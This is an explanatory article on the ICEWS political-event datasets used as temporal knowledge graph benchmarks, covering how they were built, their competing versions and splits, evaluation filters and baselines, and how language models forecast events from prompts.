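# The ICEWS datasets in temporal knowledge graph and event forecasting research

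## What are the ICEWS datasets, and how did they become standard?

The ICEWS datasets are collections of dated political events that machine-learning researchers use to test how well a program can fill gaps in a record of past events or predict future ones. The three in common use are ICEWS14, ICEWS05-15 and ICEWS18, named for the years their events cover. The events come from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, in which software turned news reports into short records of who did what to whom on which day. Computer scientists treat these collections as temporal knowledge graphs, meaning sets of facts that each link two entities by a relation and carry a date or period.

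### From news report to dated fact

According to *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data* (Schrodt, 2012), DARPA began the ICEWS programme in 2007. The programme was meant to give early warning of political crises. Several contractors built competing forecasting models, which needed far more data than people could code by hand. Schrodt cites 6.5 million news stories for 1998 to 2006.

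Programs called event coders extract events from text by searching each sentence for an actor, an action and a target. An early one, TABARI, matched sentences against large hand-written dictionaries of phrases. According to *ICEWS Event Aggregations*, by Lautenschlager, Shellman and Ward, a later program called BBN ACCENT produced the ICEWS event data. ACCENT uses statistical models of how entities relate within a text. IARPA (2016), the research agency of the US intelligence services, reported that ACCENT could identify nearly 300 types of event.

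This kind of coder needs a list of possible actors. In *ICEWS Dictionaries*, Boschee, Lautenschlager and colleagues distinguish named actors, such as the Free Syrian Army, from generic agents, such as "insurgents" or "students", and attach affiliations that can change over time. An entity in the datasets may therefore be a person, a country, or a group such as "Police (Australia)".

The coder also needs a list of event types, which ICEWS took from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme that political scientists at the University of Kansas began in 2000 to study mediation in international disputes. CAMEO has 20 broad categories, with finer ones beneath them. An air strike, for example, gets the code 195, "employ aerial weapons", under the broad category "fight". Most categories are less violent, such as making a statement, visiting, criticising or promising aid. These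 categories become the relations in the datasets.

Suppose that a news report of 4 November 2014 reads, "Catherine Ashton said she would meet Omani officials within days." The coder finds Ashton, a European Union diplomat, as the actor and Oman as the target, matches the verb phrase to a CAMEO category, and takes the date from the report. The result is a quadruple, one dated fact in the order subject, relation, object, time:

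(Catherine Ashton, Express intent to meet or negotiate, Oman, 2014-11-04)

The sentence is invented, but the quadruple is a real one that appears in *xERTE* (2020). The paper presents a forecasting method that answers a question about an entity by searching outwards through that entity's earlier events.

Researchers can test a model by hiding "Oman" in this quadruple and asking whom Ashton intended to meet. In completion, also called interpolation, the model trains on other facts from the same period, including later ones. If the training data contain a visit by Ashton to Oman on 9 November, the model can use it to infer what she said five days earlier. In forecasting, also called extrapolation, the model trains only on facts older than the question. One of the forecasting questions in *xERTE* is (Catherine Ashton, Make a visit, ?, 2014-11-09). The model predicted Oman, with the most weight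 on the quadruple of 4 November.

*Recurrent Event Network* (Jin, Qu and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes completion from forecasting. If the known facts run from t₀ to t_T, completion concerns a time t with t₀ ≤ t ≤ t_T, and forecasting concerns t > t_T. In both tasks the question usually includes the relation, the date and one of the two entities. When a model forecasts Ashton's destination, the question therefore already includes the fact that she will travel that day.

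### Three papers and what they built the data for

A version of the ICEWS event data became public on 27 March 2015 on Dataverse, Harvard's open data repository. The release came "without fanfare", according to a post at the NYU Center for Data Science. Within two years, research using the data had appeared at a major machine-learning conference.

*Know-Evolve* (Trivedi, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used the ICEWS events from 1 January to 31 December 2014, removing duplicate quadruples, events with only one actor, and self-loops, in which the same entity is both subject and object. This left about 670,000 events among 12,498 entities, with 260 relations from the finest level of CAMEO. The paper reports that about 310,000 of the roughly 40 billion possible combinations of subject, relation and object occur. The graph is therefore extremely sparse, but the combinations that do occur appear about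 twice each on average during the year.

They wanted to predict both who would be involved in an event and when it would happen. Know-Evolve gives each entity a vector, a list of numbers that changes after every event the entity takes part in. For a possible event it then computes an intensity, roughly the rate at which the event should be expected at that moment:

λ(t) = exp(g) × (t − t̄)

Here g measures how well the current vectors of subject and object fit together under the relation, and t̄ is the last time that either entity was in any event. But ICEWS records dates only to the day. Jin and colleagues later pointed out that after an entity's first event on a given day, t equals t̄ for its next event that day, so the intensity is zero for every candidate. All the candidates then tie, and the original code ranked them all first. Later forecasting work mostly dropped continuous time and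 treated each day as one graph of simultaneous events.

The names ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15, in their usual sense, come from *Learning Sequence Encoders for Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion* by García-Durán, Dumančić and Niepert (2018). They used the yearly ICEWS files to build one dataset for 2014 and another for 2005 to 2015, keeping only the most frequent entities and the facts that join two of them. They split those facts 80/10/10 into training, validation (used to choose settings and decide when to stop training) and test sets. Because the split was meant for completion, test facts fall on the same days as training facts.

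Keeping only the most frequent entities can hardly explain why ICEWS14 is so small. It has about 91,000 facts, while a smaller version of Trivedi and colleagues' data, limited to 500 entities, had about 450,000 events. Keeping some 7,000 frequent entities should leave more than that. García-Durán and colleagues do not mention any further selection, so ICEWS14 is best treated as a sample of the year's events, though exactly how they were selected is unclear.

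Their research question was whether a model gains from knowing the date. A common way to score a fact is DistMult, which gives subject, relation and object one vector each, multiplies the three position by position, and adds up the products:

score(s, p, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ · pᵢ · oᵢ

The formula has no date, so García-Durán and colleagues split the date into tokens and put them after the relation. For the Ashton quadruple, the sequence would be "express intent to meet or negotiate", then 2, 0, 1, 4 for the year, 11 for the month, and 0, 4 for the day. A recurrent neural network (an LSTM, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary) turns the sequence into a single vector, which replaces p. The date vocabulary has 32 tokens. Every fact from any November helps train the November token, whereas a model with a separate vector for each date must learn each of the 4,017 days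 in ICEWS05-15 from that day's facts alone.

The dated version, TA-DistMult, reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 47.7 on ICEWS14, against 43.9 for plain DistMult. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank that a model gives the correct entity, here in percent. The share of questions with the correct entity in first place rose from 32.3% to 36.3%. On ICEWS05-15 the MRR gain was smaller, from 45.6 to 47.4. Adding dates to another scoring formula, TransE, did not help on ICEWS14, where its MRR went from 28.0 to 27.5. Plain DistMult's score on ICEWS14 is in some ways more striking than the gain from dates, because the model has no information about the date and also cannot distinguish "A criticises B" from "B criticises A", since its formula gives the same score when subject and object change places.

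Jin and colleagues built ICEWS18 for forecasting. They collected events from 1 January to 31 October 2018 and split them by time, with the earliest facts for training, the next for validation and the latest for testing. They don't report filtering by frequency and seem not to have done so, since ICEWS18 has about 1,540 facts a day, near the 1,820 of Trivedi's 2014 data and far above the 250 of ICEWS14.

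Their method, RE-NET, predicts each day's graph from the graphs of the days before. It breaks the probability of an event into three steps: which entity acts, given the recent past; which relation, given that entity; and which object, given both. For these steps, the model keeps running summaries of the history of the whole graph, each entity, and each pair of entity and relation, respectively. After each day, RE-NET updates the summaries by pooling the vectors of an entity's neighbours in that day's graph, with different weights for different relations, and feeding the result to a recurrent network. The model treats events within a day as independent given the past, which is a simplification, since a raid and the protest against it may well happen on the same day.

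RE-NET forecasts further ahead by treating its own predictions as events that happened. It samples 1,000 likely subjects for the next day, keeps the 1,000 most probable events, updates its summaries with them, and moves on to the day after. Jin and colleagues saw this as the main advance on Know-Evolve, which needed the true events of each preceding day even during the test. They argued that a forecasting system in actual use would not have those events. RE-NET outperformed every method they compared it with, and the split by time became standard in forecasting work.

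### Which ICEWS14?

For 2014, Jin and colleagues used Trivedi's data with Trivedi's split. Others who took up forecasting wanted the smaller dataset of 2018, whose split was useless for that purpose because it mixed the days. Li, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning Based on Evolutional Representation Learning*, divided ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15 again, this time by date. *xERTE* had already made such a division, with a smaller training set. The main versions are these:

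| Version | Entities | Relations | Facts | Period | Training / validation / test | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, Trivedi and colleagues | 12,498 | 260 | 665,304 | Jan–Dec 2014 | 323,895 / none / 341,409 | by date |
| ICEWS14, García-Durán and colleagues | 6,869 | 230 | 90,730 | Jan–Dec 2014 | 72,826 / 8,941 / 8,963 | dates mixed |
| ICEWS14, Li and colleagues | 6,869 | 230 | 90,730 | Jan–Dec 2014 | 74,845 / 8,514 / 7,371 | by date |
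| ICEWS14, *xERTE* | 7,128 | 230 | 90,730 | Jan–Dec 2014 | 63,685 / 13,823 / 13,222 | by date |
| ICEWS05-15, García-Durán and colleagues | 10,094 | 251 | 461,329 | 2005–2015 | 368,962 / 46,275 / 46,092 | dates mixed |
| ICEWS05-15, Li and colleagues | 10,094 | 251 | 461,329 | 2005–2015 | 368,868 / 46,302 / 46,159 | by date |
| ICEWS05-15, *xERTE* | 10,488 | 251 | 461,329 | 2005–2015 | 322,958 / 69,224 / 69,147 | by date |
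| ICEWS18, Jin and colleagues | 23,033 | 256 | 468,558 | Jan–Oct 2018 | 373,018 / 45,995 / 49,545 | by date |

The fact counts in the table are sums of the splits. For ICEWS14, García-Durán and colleagues print a total of 96,730, but their three splits add up to 90,730, so the printed total looks like a one-digit typo. Their total for ICEWS05-15 matches the sum of its splits.

The forecasting versions are very likely the 2018 data divided differently. Li and colleagues cite García-Durán's datasets as their source and say they divided them by date. Their parts add up to 90,730 for 2014 and 461,329 for the longer period, exactly the 2018 totals, and the sets in *xERTE* have the same totals. Only a row-by-row comparison of the files would prove that the contents are the same.

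The entity counts are harder to reconcile. *xERTE* gives 7,128 entities for ICEWS14, while García-Durán and Li give 6,869. The data are probably the same, since *A Simple But Powerful Graph Encoder for Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion* (2021) lists 7,128 entities alongside the exact split sizes from 2018. The lower number may cover only entities in the 2018 training set, omitting those found only in validation or test facts. This would also explain the counts of 10,094 and 10,488 for ICEWS05-15. That is a guess, though, and none of these papers explains the difference.

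A split by date leaves many entities out of training. In the *xERTE* version, 6,180 of the 7,128 entities occur in the training set, and the other 948 first appear in the last months of the year. A model has no history for any of these 948 entities on the day it first appears.

Trivedi's 2014 data have no validation set, and the test set is larger than the training set. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Gastinger, Sztyler and colleagues found that researchers using this version also used the test set for validation, so information from the test leaked into the choice of model. The nine forecasting methods they examined were divided evenly among three versions of "ICEWS14" (Li's, that of *xERTE*, and Trivedi's), so scores published under that name are often not comparable. All nine used the same version of ICEWS18. Gastinger and colleagues recommended Li's division for ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15,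 mainly because it was already among the most common.

Some papers describe the datasets with small errors. *A Simple But Powerful Graph Encoder for Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion* lists 386,962 training facts for ICEWS05-15, but the original has 368,962. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities* (2026) credits its ICEWS14 to Trivedi and colleagues but lists 7,128 entities and 90,730 facts, which are the figures for García-Durán's version. The size of the training set is therefore a more reliable guide than the citation to which ICEWS14 a paper used.

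### Why researchers kept using them

Researchers seldom explain why they chose a benchmark, so much of the answer is inference. The only reason they state is comparison with earlier work. *Hyperbolic Temporal Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Relational and Time Curvatures* (2021) uses ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15 "for fair comparisons", because previous papers had used them. *MetaTKG* (2023) likewise follows Li's division of the data and repeats its counts. The practice reinforces itself because each new paper adds results that later researchers will want to beat.

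Free access must have helped the ICEWS datasets become standard. The source data were on Dataverse, and García-Durán and colleagues put their finished splits online under a permissive licence, so newcomers could skip the cleaning.

The smaller size of the 2018 version of ICEWS14 probably also helped it become standard. For each test fact, the standard test scores every entity in the dataset as a possible answer, once with the object missing and once with the subject missing. That takes about 128 million scores on this version (8,963 test facts, two questions each, 7,128 candidates) and would take about 8.5 billion on Trivedi's data. García-Durán and colleagues said they trimmed another dataset, from Wikidata, because its number of entities made the usual metrics hard to compute.

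The daily dates are also convenient, though this is again an inference. They divide a year into 365 graphs with hundreds of events each, a long enough sequence for a recurrent network to learn from. Datasets from encyclopedic sources such as Wikidata and YAGO generally come in yearly steps, and their facts tend to last, as a term of office does, whereas ICEWS events occur on a particular day and recur. The most similar dataset, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), is also machine-coded news, in steps of 15 minutes. Its entities are often vague, while most ICEWS names include the country. Li and colleagues found that 28 of GDELT's 50 most frequent entities were abstractions such as "police" or "government" with no country attached, and that all the models they tried did similarly badly on it.

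According to andybega, who maintains a software package for downloading the data, ICEWS ended on 11 April 2023, although the old files are still available. Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers* presents POLECAT, a newer dataset of machine-coded events, as its intended successor. Researchers still use the ICEWS benchmarks. *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities*, from April 2026, uses all three subsets to study entities with no history, and counts 1,301 of them in ICEWS14 and 3,434 in ICEWS18. *TeRoR*, from June 2026, tests a new completion method on ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15, with the same training, validation and test counts that García-Durán and colleagues published in 2018.

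## How are predictions scored, and how much do models add to repeating the past?

Researchers score a prediction on the ICEWS datasets by how high the model ranks the correct entity. In an invented example, the question is which country a certain foreign minister will visit on 10 May, and the correct answer is Japan. The model scores every entity in the dataset and ranks China first, India second and Japan third. The minister also visited India on 10 May and had visited China the year before.

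Japan's "raw" rank is third. This rank penalizes the model for placing India above Japan, even though India was also a correct answer. Researchers therefore usually remove other correct answers before computing the rank, using one of two rules. The time-aware filter removes only answers that were true on the day in question, which drops India and moves Japan up to second. The static filter removes every answer that was true at any time in the dataset. This also drops China, so Japan ranks first even though the model's top prediction, China, was wrong for that day.

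MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct entity. This question would contribute 1/3 with no filter, 1/2 with the time-aware filter and 1 with the static filter. Hits@k is the share of questions with the correct entity among the top k. Japan counts towards Hits@3 in all three cases, but towards Hits@1 only with the static filter. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving the correct entity from second place to first adds 0.5 to a question's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01.

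The static filter comes from work on undated facts, where it makes sense. On dated events it favours models that repeat the past. Suppose a rule ranked every country the minister has ever visited, in any order, ahead of all the others. Whenever the correct answer was one of those countries, the static filter would remove the other visited countries and the correct answer would rank first. About 52% of the test facts in ICEWS14 had happened before, so this rule would reach an MRR of at least 52 without using dates. RE-GCN, the neural model that Li and colleagues published with their division of the data, has an MRR of about 42 with the time-aware filter.

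### Why published scores did not match

In 2023, Gastinger and colleagues compared the settings used for nine forecasting methods and found four inconsistencies, including the choice of filter. No two methods had used the same settings throughout. In the original RE-NET paper, Jin and colleagues used a static filter and reported an MRR of 42.93 on ICEWS18. In the 2023 re-run, with the time-aware filter, RE-NET scored 27.86. Both tests were multi-step and used the same version of ICEWS18, so the filter is probably the main reason for the drop.

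The filter also changed which method looked best. CyGNet, which has a component that copies past answers, had the highest MRR of the multi-step methods on all five datasets with the static filter, but on none with the time-aware filter.

Papers also differed in how much information the model received during the test. In single-step prediction, the model forecasts one day, then receives that day's true events before it forecasts the next. In multi-step prediction, it must forecast the whole test period without them, and its scores tend to fall as the days go by. On ICEWS14, RE-GCN's MRR was 37.82 multi-step and 42.11 single-step. TLogic, which learns rules by tracing chains of past events backwards, scored 35.48 and 42.53, so it was behind RE-GCN in multi-step prediction and slightly ahead in single-step. Both settings are valid, since an analyst might update a forecast every morning or have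 to write next month's outlook today. But several papers had compared single-step scores with multi-step ones without pointing out the difference.

The other two inconsistencies concerned the data. Papers used different versions of the same dataset, as with the three versions of ICEWS14, and differed in whether they let a model use the validation events when forecasting the test period. ICEWS14 has 30 validation days, so a multi-step model that ignores them has to forecast the first test day from data that ends 31 days earlier. On WIKI, a dataset of dated facts from Wikidata, this choice changed TLogic's MRR by more than 30 points at the start of the test period.

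Gastinger and colleagues re-ran eight methods under the same conditions. They used the time-aware filter and Li's division of the data, made validation events available during the test, and reported single-step and multi-step results separately. They could run each method only once, so small differences between scores may be noise. Han, Zhang and colleagues had already re-evaluated completion models under a common framework in *Time-dependent Entity Embedding Is Not All You Need* (2021).

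### A forecaster that only repeats

A common protocol shows which model is better, but not whether any of them is good. For that one needs a simple method to compare them with. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, proposed the recurrency baseline, which predicts that past facts will recur. For a possible fact on day t, its main formula is:

score(s, r, o, t) = Σₖ 2^(λ(k − t)) ÷ Σᵢ 2^(λ(i − t))

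The upper sum runs over the past days k on which the same subject, relation and object occurred together. The lower sum runs over all past days i and is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The number λ sets how fast old events lose weight.

Suppose it is day 10, and the minister has visited country A on days 2, 4 and 6 and country B on day 9. If λ = 0, every past visit counts as 1, so A scores 3, B scores 1, and A ranks first. If λ = 1, a visit's weight halves each day, so A scores about 0.08 (2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁶ + 2⁻⁴), B scores 0.5 (2⁻¹), and B ranks first. The order flips at a λ of about 0.34. At λ = 1, the latest event always outweighs all earlier ones combined, so the country visited last ranks first, however rarely the minister goes there.

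The baseline chooses λ separately for each relation by trying 14 values on the validation data, which is essentially its only training. A second term, with a very small weight, counts how often an entity has been the object of the relation with any subject. This term breaks ties and orders never-seen candidates.

The baseline beat every published method in the comparison on two of the five datasets, GDELT and YAGO. On GDELT its MRR was 24.5, against 21.7 for the runner-up. On YAGO, repetition is nearly the whole task, since 92.7% of test facts also held one time step earlier. On the ICEWS datasets, the baseline lost to most methods and beat only TRKG and TANGO. Its MRR was 37.2 on ICEWS14 and 28.7 on ICEWS18, against 44.0 and 33.7 for TiRGN, a graph model that also keeps a record of repeated facts.

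The ICEWS datasets leave more room for a model to improve on repeating the past. Of the test facts, 52.4% on ICEWS14 and 50.4% on ICEWS18 had occurred on some earlier day, but only about one in ten had occurred the day before. A method that only repeats past facts cannot predict the other half. Still, the models had not fully learned to repeat past facts. On ICEWS14, RE-GCN did worse than the baseline at predicting who visits whom, and TLogic did worse on arrests.

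### Where the gain comes from

In *A Multi-Expert Structural-Semantic Hybrid Framework for Unveiling Historical Patterns*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025) split the ICEWS14 test set into repeated and new facts. RE-GCN had an MRR of 66.75 on repeated facts and 24.22 on new ones. CENET, which tries to distinguish the two kinds, had 68.32 and 15.02. They counted 41.6% of the test facts as repeats, so about two-thirds of RE-GCN's overall score comes from repeated facts.

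The recurrency baseline does about as well as RE-GCN on repeats. Without its second term, it can score almost nothing on new facts but still has an MRR of 36.3 over the whole test set, which works out to about 69 on the repeated facts. The comparison is rough because the two papers report different shares of repeats for the same test set (52.4% and 41.6%), though both define a repeat as a fact with any earlier occurrence. Deng and colleagues may have left out repeats of events from the validation and test months, but they don't say so. Either way, RE-GCN's advantage over the baseline seems to come from the new facts.

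Simple rules can predict some of these new facts. Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *CountTRuCoLa*, built a forecaster from rules that each use at most one kind of past fact. For example, one rule is that if X expressed an intention to meet Y, X will later consult Y. For each rule, the model learns a separate curve for how confidence falls with the time since the past fact, and adjusts it for how often that fact occurred. One ICEWS14 question was whom a politician, listed as Alexis T., would consult. CountTRuCoLa ranked the correct person first, mainly because ICEWS had recorded an intention to meet four days earlier. RE-GCN ranked the same person eighth, possibly because its window covers only three days.

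They also tested the rule types separately on ICEWS14. Rules that only repeat the same relation gave an MRR of 35.6, close to the recurrency baseline. Adding rules that predict one relation from another between the same two entities raised the MRR to 42.8, slightly above RE-GCN and TLogic. The full set, which includes rules about particular entities and general frequencies, reached 45.0. Much of the neural models' gain over repetition may therefore come from learning which events tend to follow others between the same two entities.

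### Comparable scores in 2025 and 2026

CountTRuCoLa's comparison follows the 2023 protocol. A second set of scores comes from *Strikingness-Aware Evaluation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Huang, Zhang and Wei, 2026), which also uses the time-aware filter. The paper describes its data only as split by date, but its scores for RE-GCN and TLogic are within 0.4 points of the 2023 single-step results, so it almost certainly used the same dataset versions and setting. The table gives MRR for single-step prediction with the time-aware filter, on Li's ICEWS14 and the usual ICEWS18.

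| Method | Approach | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrency baseline | Repeats past facts | 37.2 | 28.7 | Gastinger and colleagues, 2024 |
| RE-GCN | Neural network over recent daily graphs | 42.1 | 32.6 | Gastinger and colleagues, 2023 |
| TLogic | Rules over chains of past events | 42.5 | 29.6 | Gastinger and colleagues, 2023 |
| TiRGN | Daily graphs plus a record of repeated facts | 44.0 | 33.7 | Gastinger and colleagues, 2024 |
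| CountTRuCoLa | Rules with at most one past fact | 45.0 | 32.8 | Gastinger and colleagues, 2025 |
| CognTKE | Neural search along chains of up to four events | 46.1 | 35.2 | Gastinger and colleagues, 2025 |
| LogCL | Neural network over recent and long-term history | 48.84 | 35.43 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Ensemble | Weighted sum of two models' scores | 51.35 | 37.74 | Huang and colleagues, 2026 |

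LogCL, the best single model in the table, scores about 12 points above the baseline on ICEWS14 and about 7 points above it on ICEWS18. On ICEWS14 it also scores about 4 points above CountTRuCoLa, which uses simple rules. These gains over repetition are real but modest for models this complex.

The table is short partly because many published scores are not comparable. The CountTRuCoLa paper describes 31 earlier methods but leaves 20 out of its comparison. Eight had no public code. Three reported no time-aware scores, and three others, including RE-NET and CyGNet, run only in the multi-step setting. Three used different versions of the datasets, and one addressed a different task, predicting relations that never appear in training. For HERLN, it was unclear which filter was used for the scores, and the code did not run.

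INFER, the last of the 20, gave the correct entity the best possible rank whenever it tied with other candidates. Under this rule, a model that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect MRR. The same kind of flaw had inflated Know-Evolve's scores.

Researchers cannot always reproduce published scores, even with public code. DiMNet's paper reports an MRR of 45.7 on ICEWS14, but Gastinger and colleagues got 41.4 when they ran its code, and they could not explain the difference. At about 4 points, it is as large as most of the gaps in the table. They did reproduce CognTKE's published ICEWS14 score exactly.

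### Does the test ask the right questions?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TKGB* that the standard task is too easy in a way that no filter can fix. For each question, they collected the past answers, meaning every object that had earlier occurred with the same subject and relation. On ICEWS14, 43.1% of test questions had only 1 to 10 past answers. If the correct answer is in such a small set, a model can guarantee success at Hits@10 by listing the whole set, without using any information about timing. TLogic's Hits@10 was 98.1% on these questions and 46.0% on all the others.

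The effect remains under a stricter measure, Hits@1, on which TLogic scored 75.2% on the easy questions and 16.2% on the rest. Fewer than 43.1% of the questions were easy, because the correct answer often lies outside the small set. If TLogic's overall scores were the same as in the 2023 re-run, both measures give an estimate of about 28%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since it uses the answers to pick out the easy questions. Any sensible forecaster would do better on events that turned out to be repeats, and correctly predicting a repeat is still a correct forecast. Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the question already reveals that the subject will act on that day, and how. Such a question can be realistic for a minister's visit, because some trips are public weeks ahead. It rarely is for an arrest or an air strike, because one usually wants to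 know whether the event will happen at all.

They propose four other tasks:

- deciding which entities will be active at all on a given date
- predicting both the relation and the object when only the subject is known
- telling facts that still hold from facts that have expired
- predicting objects outside the most frequent past answers

The tests used new datasets made from GDELT events and Wikidata facts, including test sets of events from 28 August to 27 September 2026, so the results do not transfer directly to ICEWS. Most models were close to chance at telling active entities from ones that had been prominent but were now inactive. On daily political events, with only the subject known, RE-GCN found 10.1% of the true relation-object pairs in its top 100 guesses and TLogic found 3.0%. INFER found 40.9%, much more than the other two but still less than half. On the rare objects, RE-GCN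 had an MRR of 4.6 and CognTKE had 42.8, although CognTKE fell to 9.8 when the same kind of data came in monthly steps. With daily data, at least one model therefore does much more than repeat frequent answers.

Deng and colleagues count repeats of past events as 41.6% of the test facts on ICEWS14, 42.1% on ICEWS18 and 54.0% on ICEWS05-15. They consider this balance suitable for testing a model on both repeated and new events. That works if papers report the two kinds separately, as theirs does, because a single average hides which kind a model predicts well.

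Huang and colleagues keep the data and the questions but change how much each one counts. They introduce their proposal with an older figure, that over 80% of ICEWS events had happened before, which is well above the roughly half that others counted in the test sets. Their method gives each test event a "strikingness" between 0 and 1. It uses simple rules to find similar events that might have happened instead, with another subject, object or relation, and estimates from past events how likely each one was. An event is striking if the alternatives looked more likely than it did. France consulting Germany scores 0.005, and Malaysia signing an agreement with Hong Kong scores 0.682. The weighted MRR is then:

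weighted MRR = Σ (strikingness + 0.1) ÷ rank, divided by Σ (strikingness + 0.1)

The most striking event counts 11 times as much as the least striking one. On ICEWS14, this weighting lowers the recurrency baseline's score from 37.12 to 19.47, but LogCL's only from 48.84 to 38.17. TLogic and RE-GCN both score about 42.5 on the ordinary measure, but 24.92 and 29.92 respectively on the weighted one. The ensemble's lead over LogCL shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5 because its advantage was mainly on routine events.

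Part of this result follows from the method. The weights come from rules about past events, so any forecaster that relies on such rules will do badly on events the rules make look unlikely. Mistakes in coding news reports also tend to look unlikely, and the weighted score would reward a model for predicting them. The constant 0.1 is a judgement about how much a surprising event should matter, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. On ICEWS18, a larger constant puts the ensemble ahead of LogCL, and a smaller one puts LogCL ahead. To check the strikingness values against human opinion, they had six graduate students in AI judge which event was more striking in 3,000 pairs. The students' agreement with the method averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

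## What have the datasets shown about forecasting by language models?

The forecasters described so far all learned from ICEWS events, even if only by fitting one number per relation. A large language model instead learns from general text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model could forecast ICEWS events by in-context learning, in which the model answers from examples in its prompt without further training.

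### From a question to a prompt

Take the earlier question of where Catherine Ashton would go on 9 November 2014. The method first collects up to 100 past facts. In the "entity" version, these are all facts with Ashton as the subject. In the "pair" version, they are only her past visits. It then lists the facts by date, gives each object a number, and ends with the question, leaving the object blank:

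```
280: [Catherine Ashton, Consult, 0. Iran]
296: [Catherine Ashton, Make a visit, 1. China]
308: [Catherine Ashton, Express intent to meet or negotiate, 2. Oman]
313: [Catherine Ashton, Make a visit,
```

The first two lines are invented, and the days are counted from 1 January 2014. The model continues the text, probably with a number, because every earlier line has a number where the last one breaks off. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probabilities of "0", "1" and "2" rank the three countries. If "2" is the most likely, the forecast is Oman. The prompt uses numbers because a name such as "Police (Australia)" takes several tokens, which makes the probabilities of names hard to compare.

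An entity that is missing from the listed facts has no number, so this method can never predict it.

### How well the plain prompt worked

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 124 million to 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Their main results use GPT-NeoX, the largest of the open models. In single-step prediction on ICEWS14, it ranked the correct entity first for 32.4% of questions, compared with 31.3% for RE-GCN and 33.2% for TLogic. On ICEWS18, its best version reached 19.6%, compared with 22.3% for RE-GCN and 20.4% for TLogic. These scores use the time-aware filter and the same data versions as the 2023 re-run of graph methods.

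GPT-NeoX did worse than RE-GCN on Hits@10, scoring 56.5% against 62.6% on ICEWS14 and 41.4% against 52.5% on ICEWS18. Some of this gap must arise because GPT-NeoX could only predict entities that appeared in its prompt. In multi-step prediction on ICEWS14, its Hits@1 of 24.7% was lower than that of all four trained methods in the comparison.

They also compared GPT-NeoX with two simple rules, one that picks the most frequent object in the listed facts and one that picks the most recent. On ICEWS14, the rules had a Hits@1 of 24.3% and 22.8%, at least about 8 points below GPT-NeoX. On ICEWS18, the better rule had 14.1%. GPT-NeoX had almost no lead on Hits@10, where the better rule had 53.6% on ICEWS14 and 40.9% on ICEWS18.

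These rules are rather weak baselines, because they seem to ignore the relation. Only 52.4% of the ICEWS14 test facts had occurred before, so a rule that used only Ashton's past visits to predict a visit could not reach a Hits@10 of 53.6%. The rules probably chose the country she had dealt with most, or most recently, through any kind of event.

The recurrency baseline does use the relation, but its comparable score is an MRR, and Lee and colleagues did not report one for GPT-NeoX. Their Hits@k scores do give a range for it. An answer counted in Hits@3 but not in Hits@1 must rank second or third, so its reciprocal rank is between 1/3 and 1/2. On ICEWS14, GPT-NeoX's MRR must be between about 38 and 46, at least slightly above the baseline's 37.2. On ICEWS18, the range is about 24 to 33, which includes the baseline's 28.7, so either could be ahead.

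The model made some use of the timing of the facts. Its Hits@1 fell when the prompt had no dates, and fell further when the facts were also shuffled. Longer histories and larger models both improved the results.

### Replacing names with numbers

The most informative control in the paper removes the names. Each entity and relation becomes an arbitrary number, so the end of the Ashton prompt might read:

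```
308: [14, 52, 2. 871]
313: [14, 8,
```

With GPT-J and the entity version of the history, Hits@1 on ICEWS14 was 29.3% when the prompts used numbers and 28.5% when they used names. On ICEWS18 it was 16.0% with numbers and 14.9% with names. The average difference over all the datasets was about 0.4 points. The GPT-NeoX scores above also came from prompts without names.

If the prompt contains only "14, 52, 871", nothing in it indicates that the question concerns a European diplomat, so the model can hardly use world knowledge or memorized facts about her trip. It can still count how often each object occurs, identify the most recent one, and perhaps detect that relation 8 has tended to follow relation 52 with the same object. The control is therefore good evidence that matching patterns within the prompt is enough to reach these scores. The rules in CountTRuCoLa use similar patterns, although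 that method learns its rules from the whole training set.

Public benchmark files often store the facts as rows of numbers, so a model trained on those files could still, in theory, recognise the rows if the prompts used the same numbering. A fresh random numbering for each prompt would prevent this.

Similar scores also don't prove that GPT-J ignored the names when it had them, since names might help on some questions and distract on others. Applying the result to later models is a larger problem, because they can store far more about past events. In the same paper, gpt-3.5-turbo already did somewhat better with names, at 18.6% against 16.2% with numbers. The control cannot show whether such a gain comes from remembering the event or just from knowing that diplomats visit countries more often than they visit rebel groups.

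### Better facts and light training

*GenTKG* (Liao, Jia and colleagues, 2023) changed which facts go into the prompt. Its method learns rules from the training data about which relations tend to precede others between the same two entities. In ICEWS14, Angela Merkel spoke to Barack Obama by telephone on 22 July 2014 and consulted him on 9 August. For a question about whom Merkel will consult, the method retrieves up to about 50 facts, including her past telephone calls as well as her past consultations.

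They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 example questions. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The fine-tuned model reached a Hits@1 of 36.9% on ICEWS14 and 24.3% on ICEWS18. Without fine-tuning, the new retrieval raised GPT-NeoX's Hits@1 to 35.0% and 21.1%.

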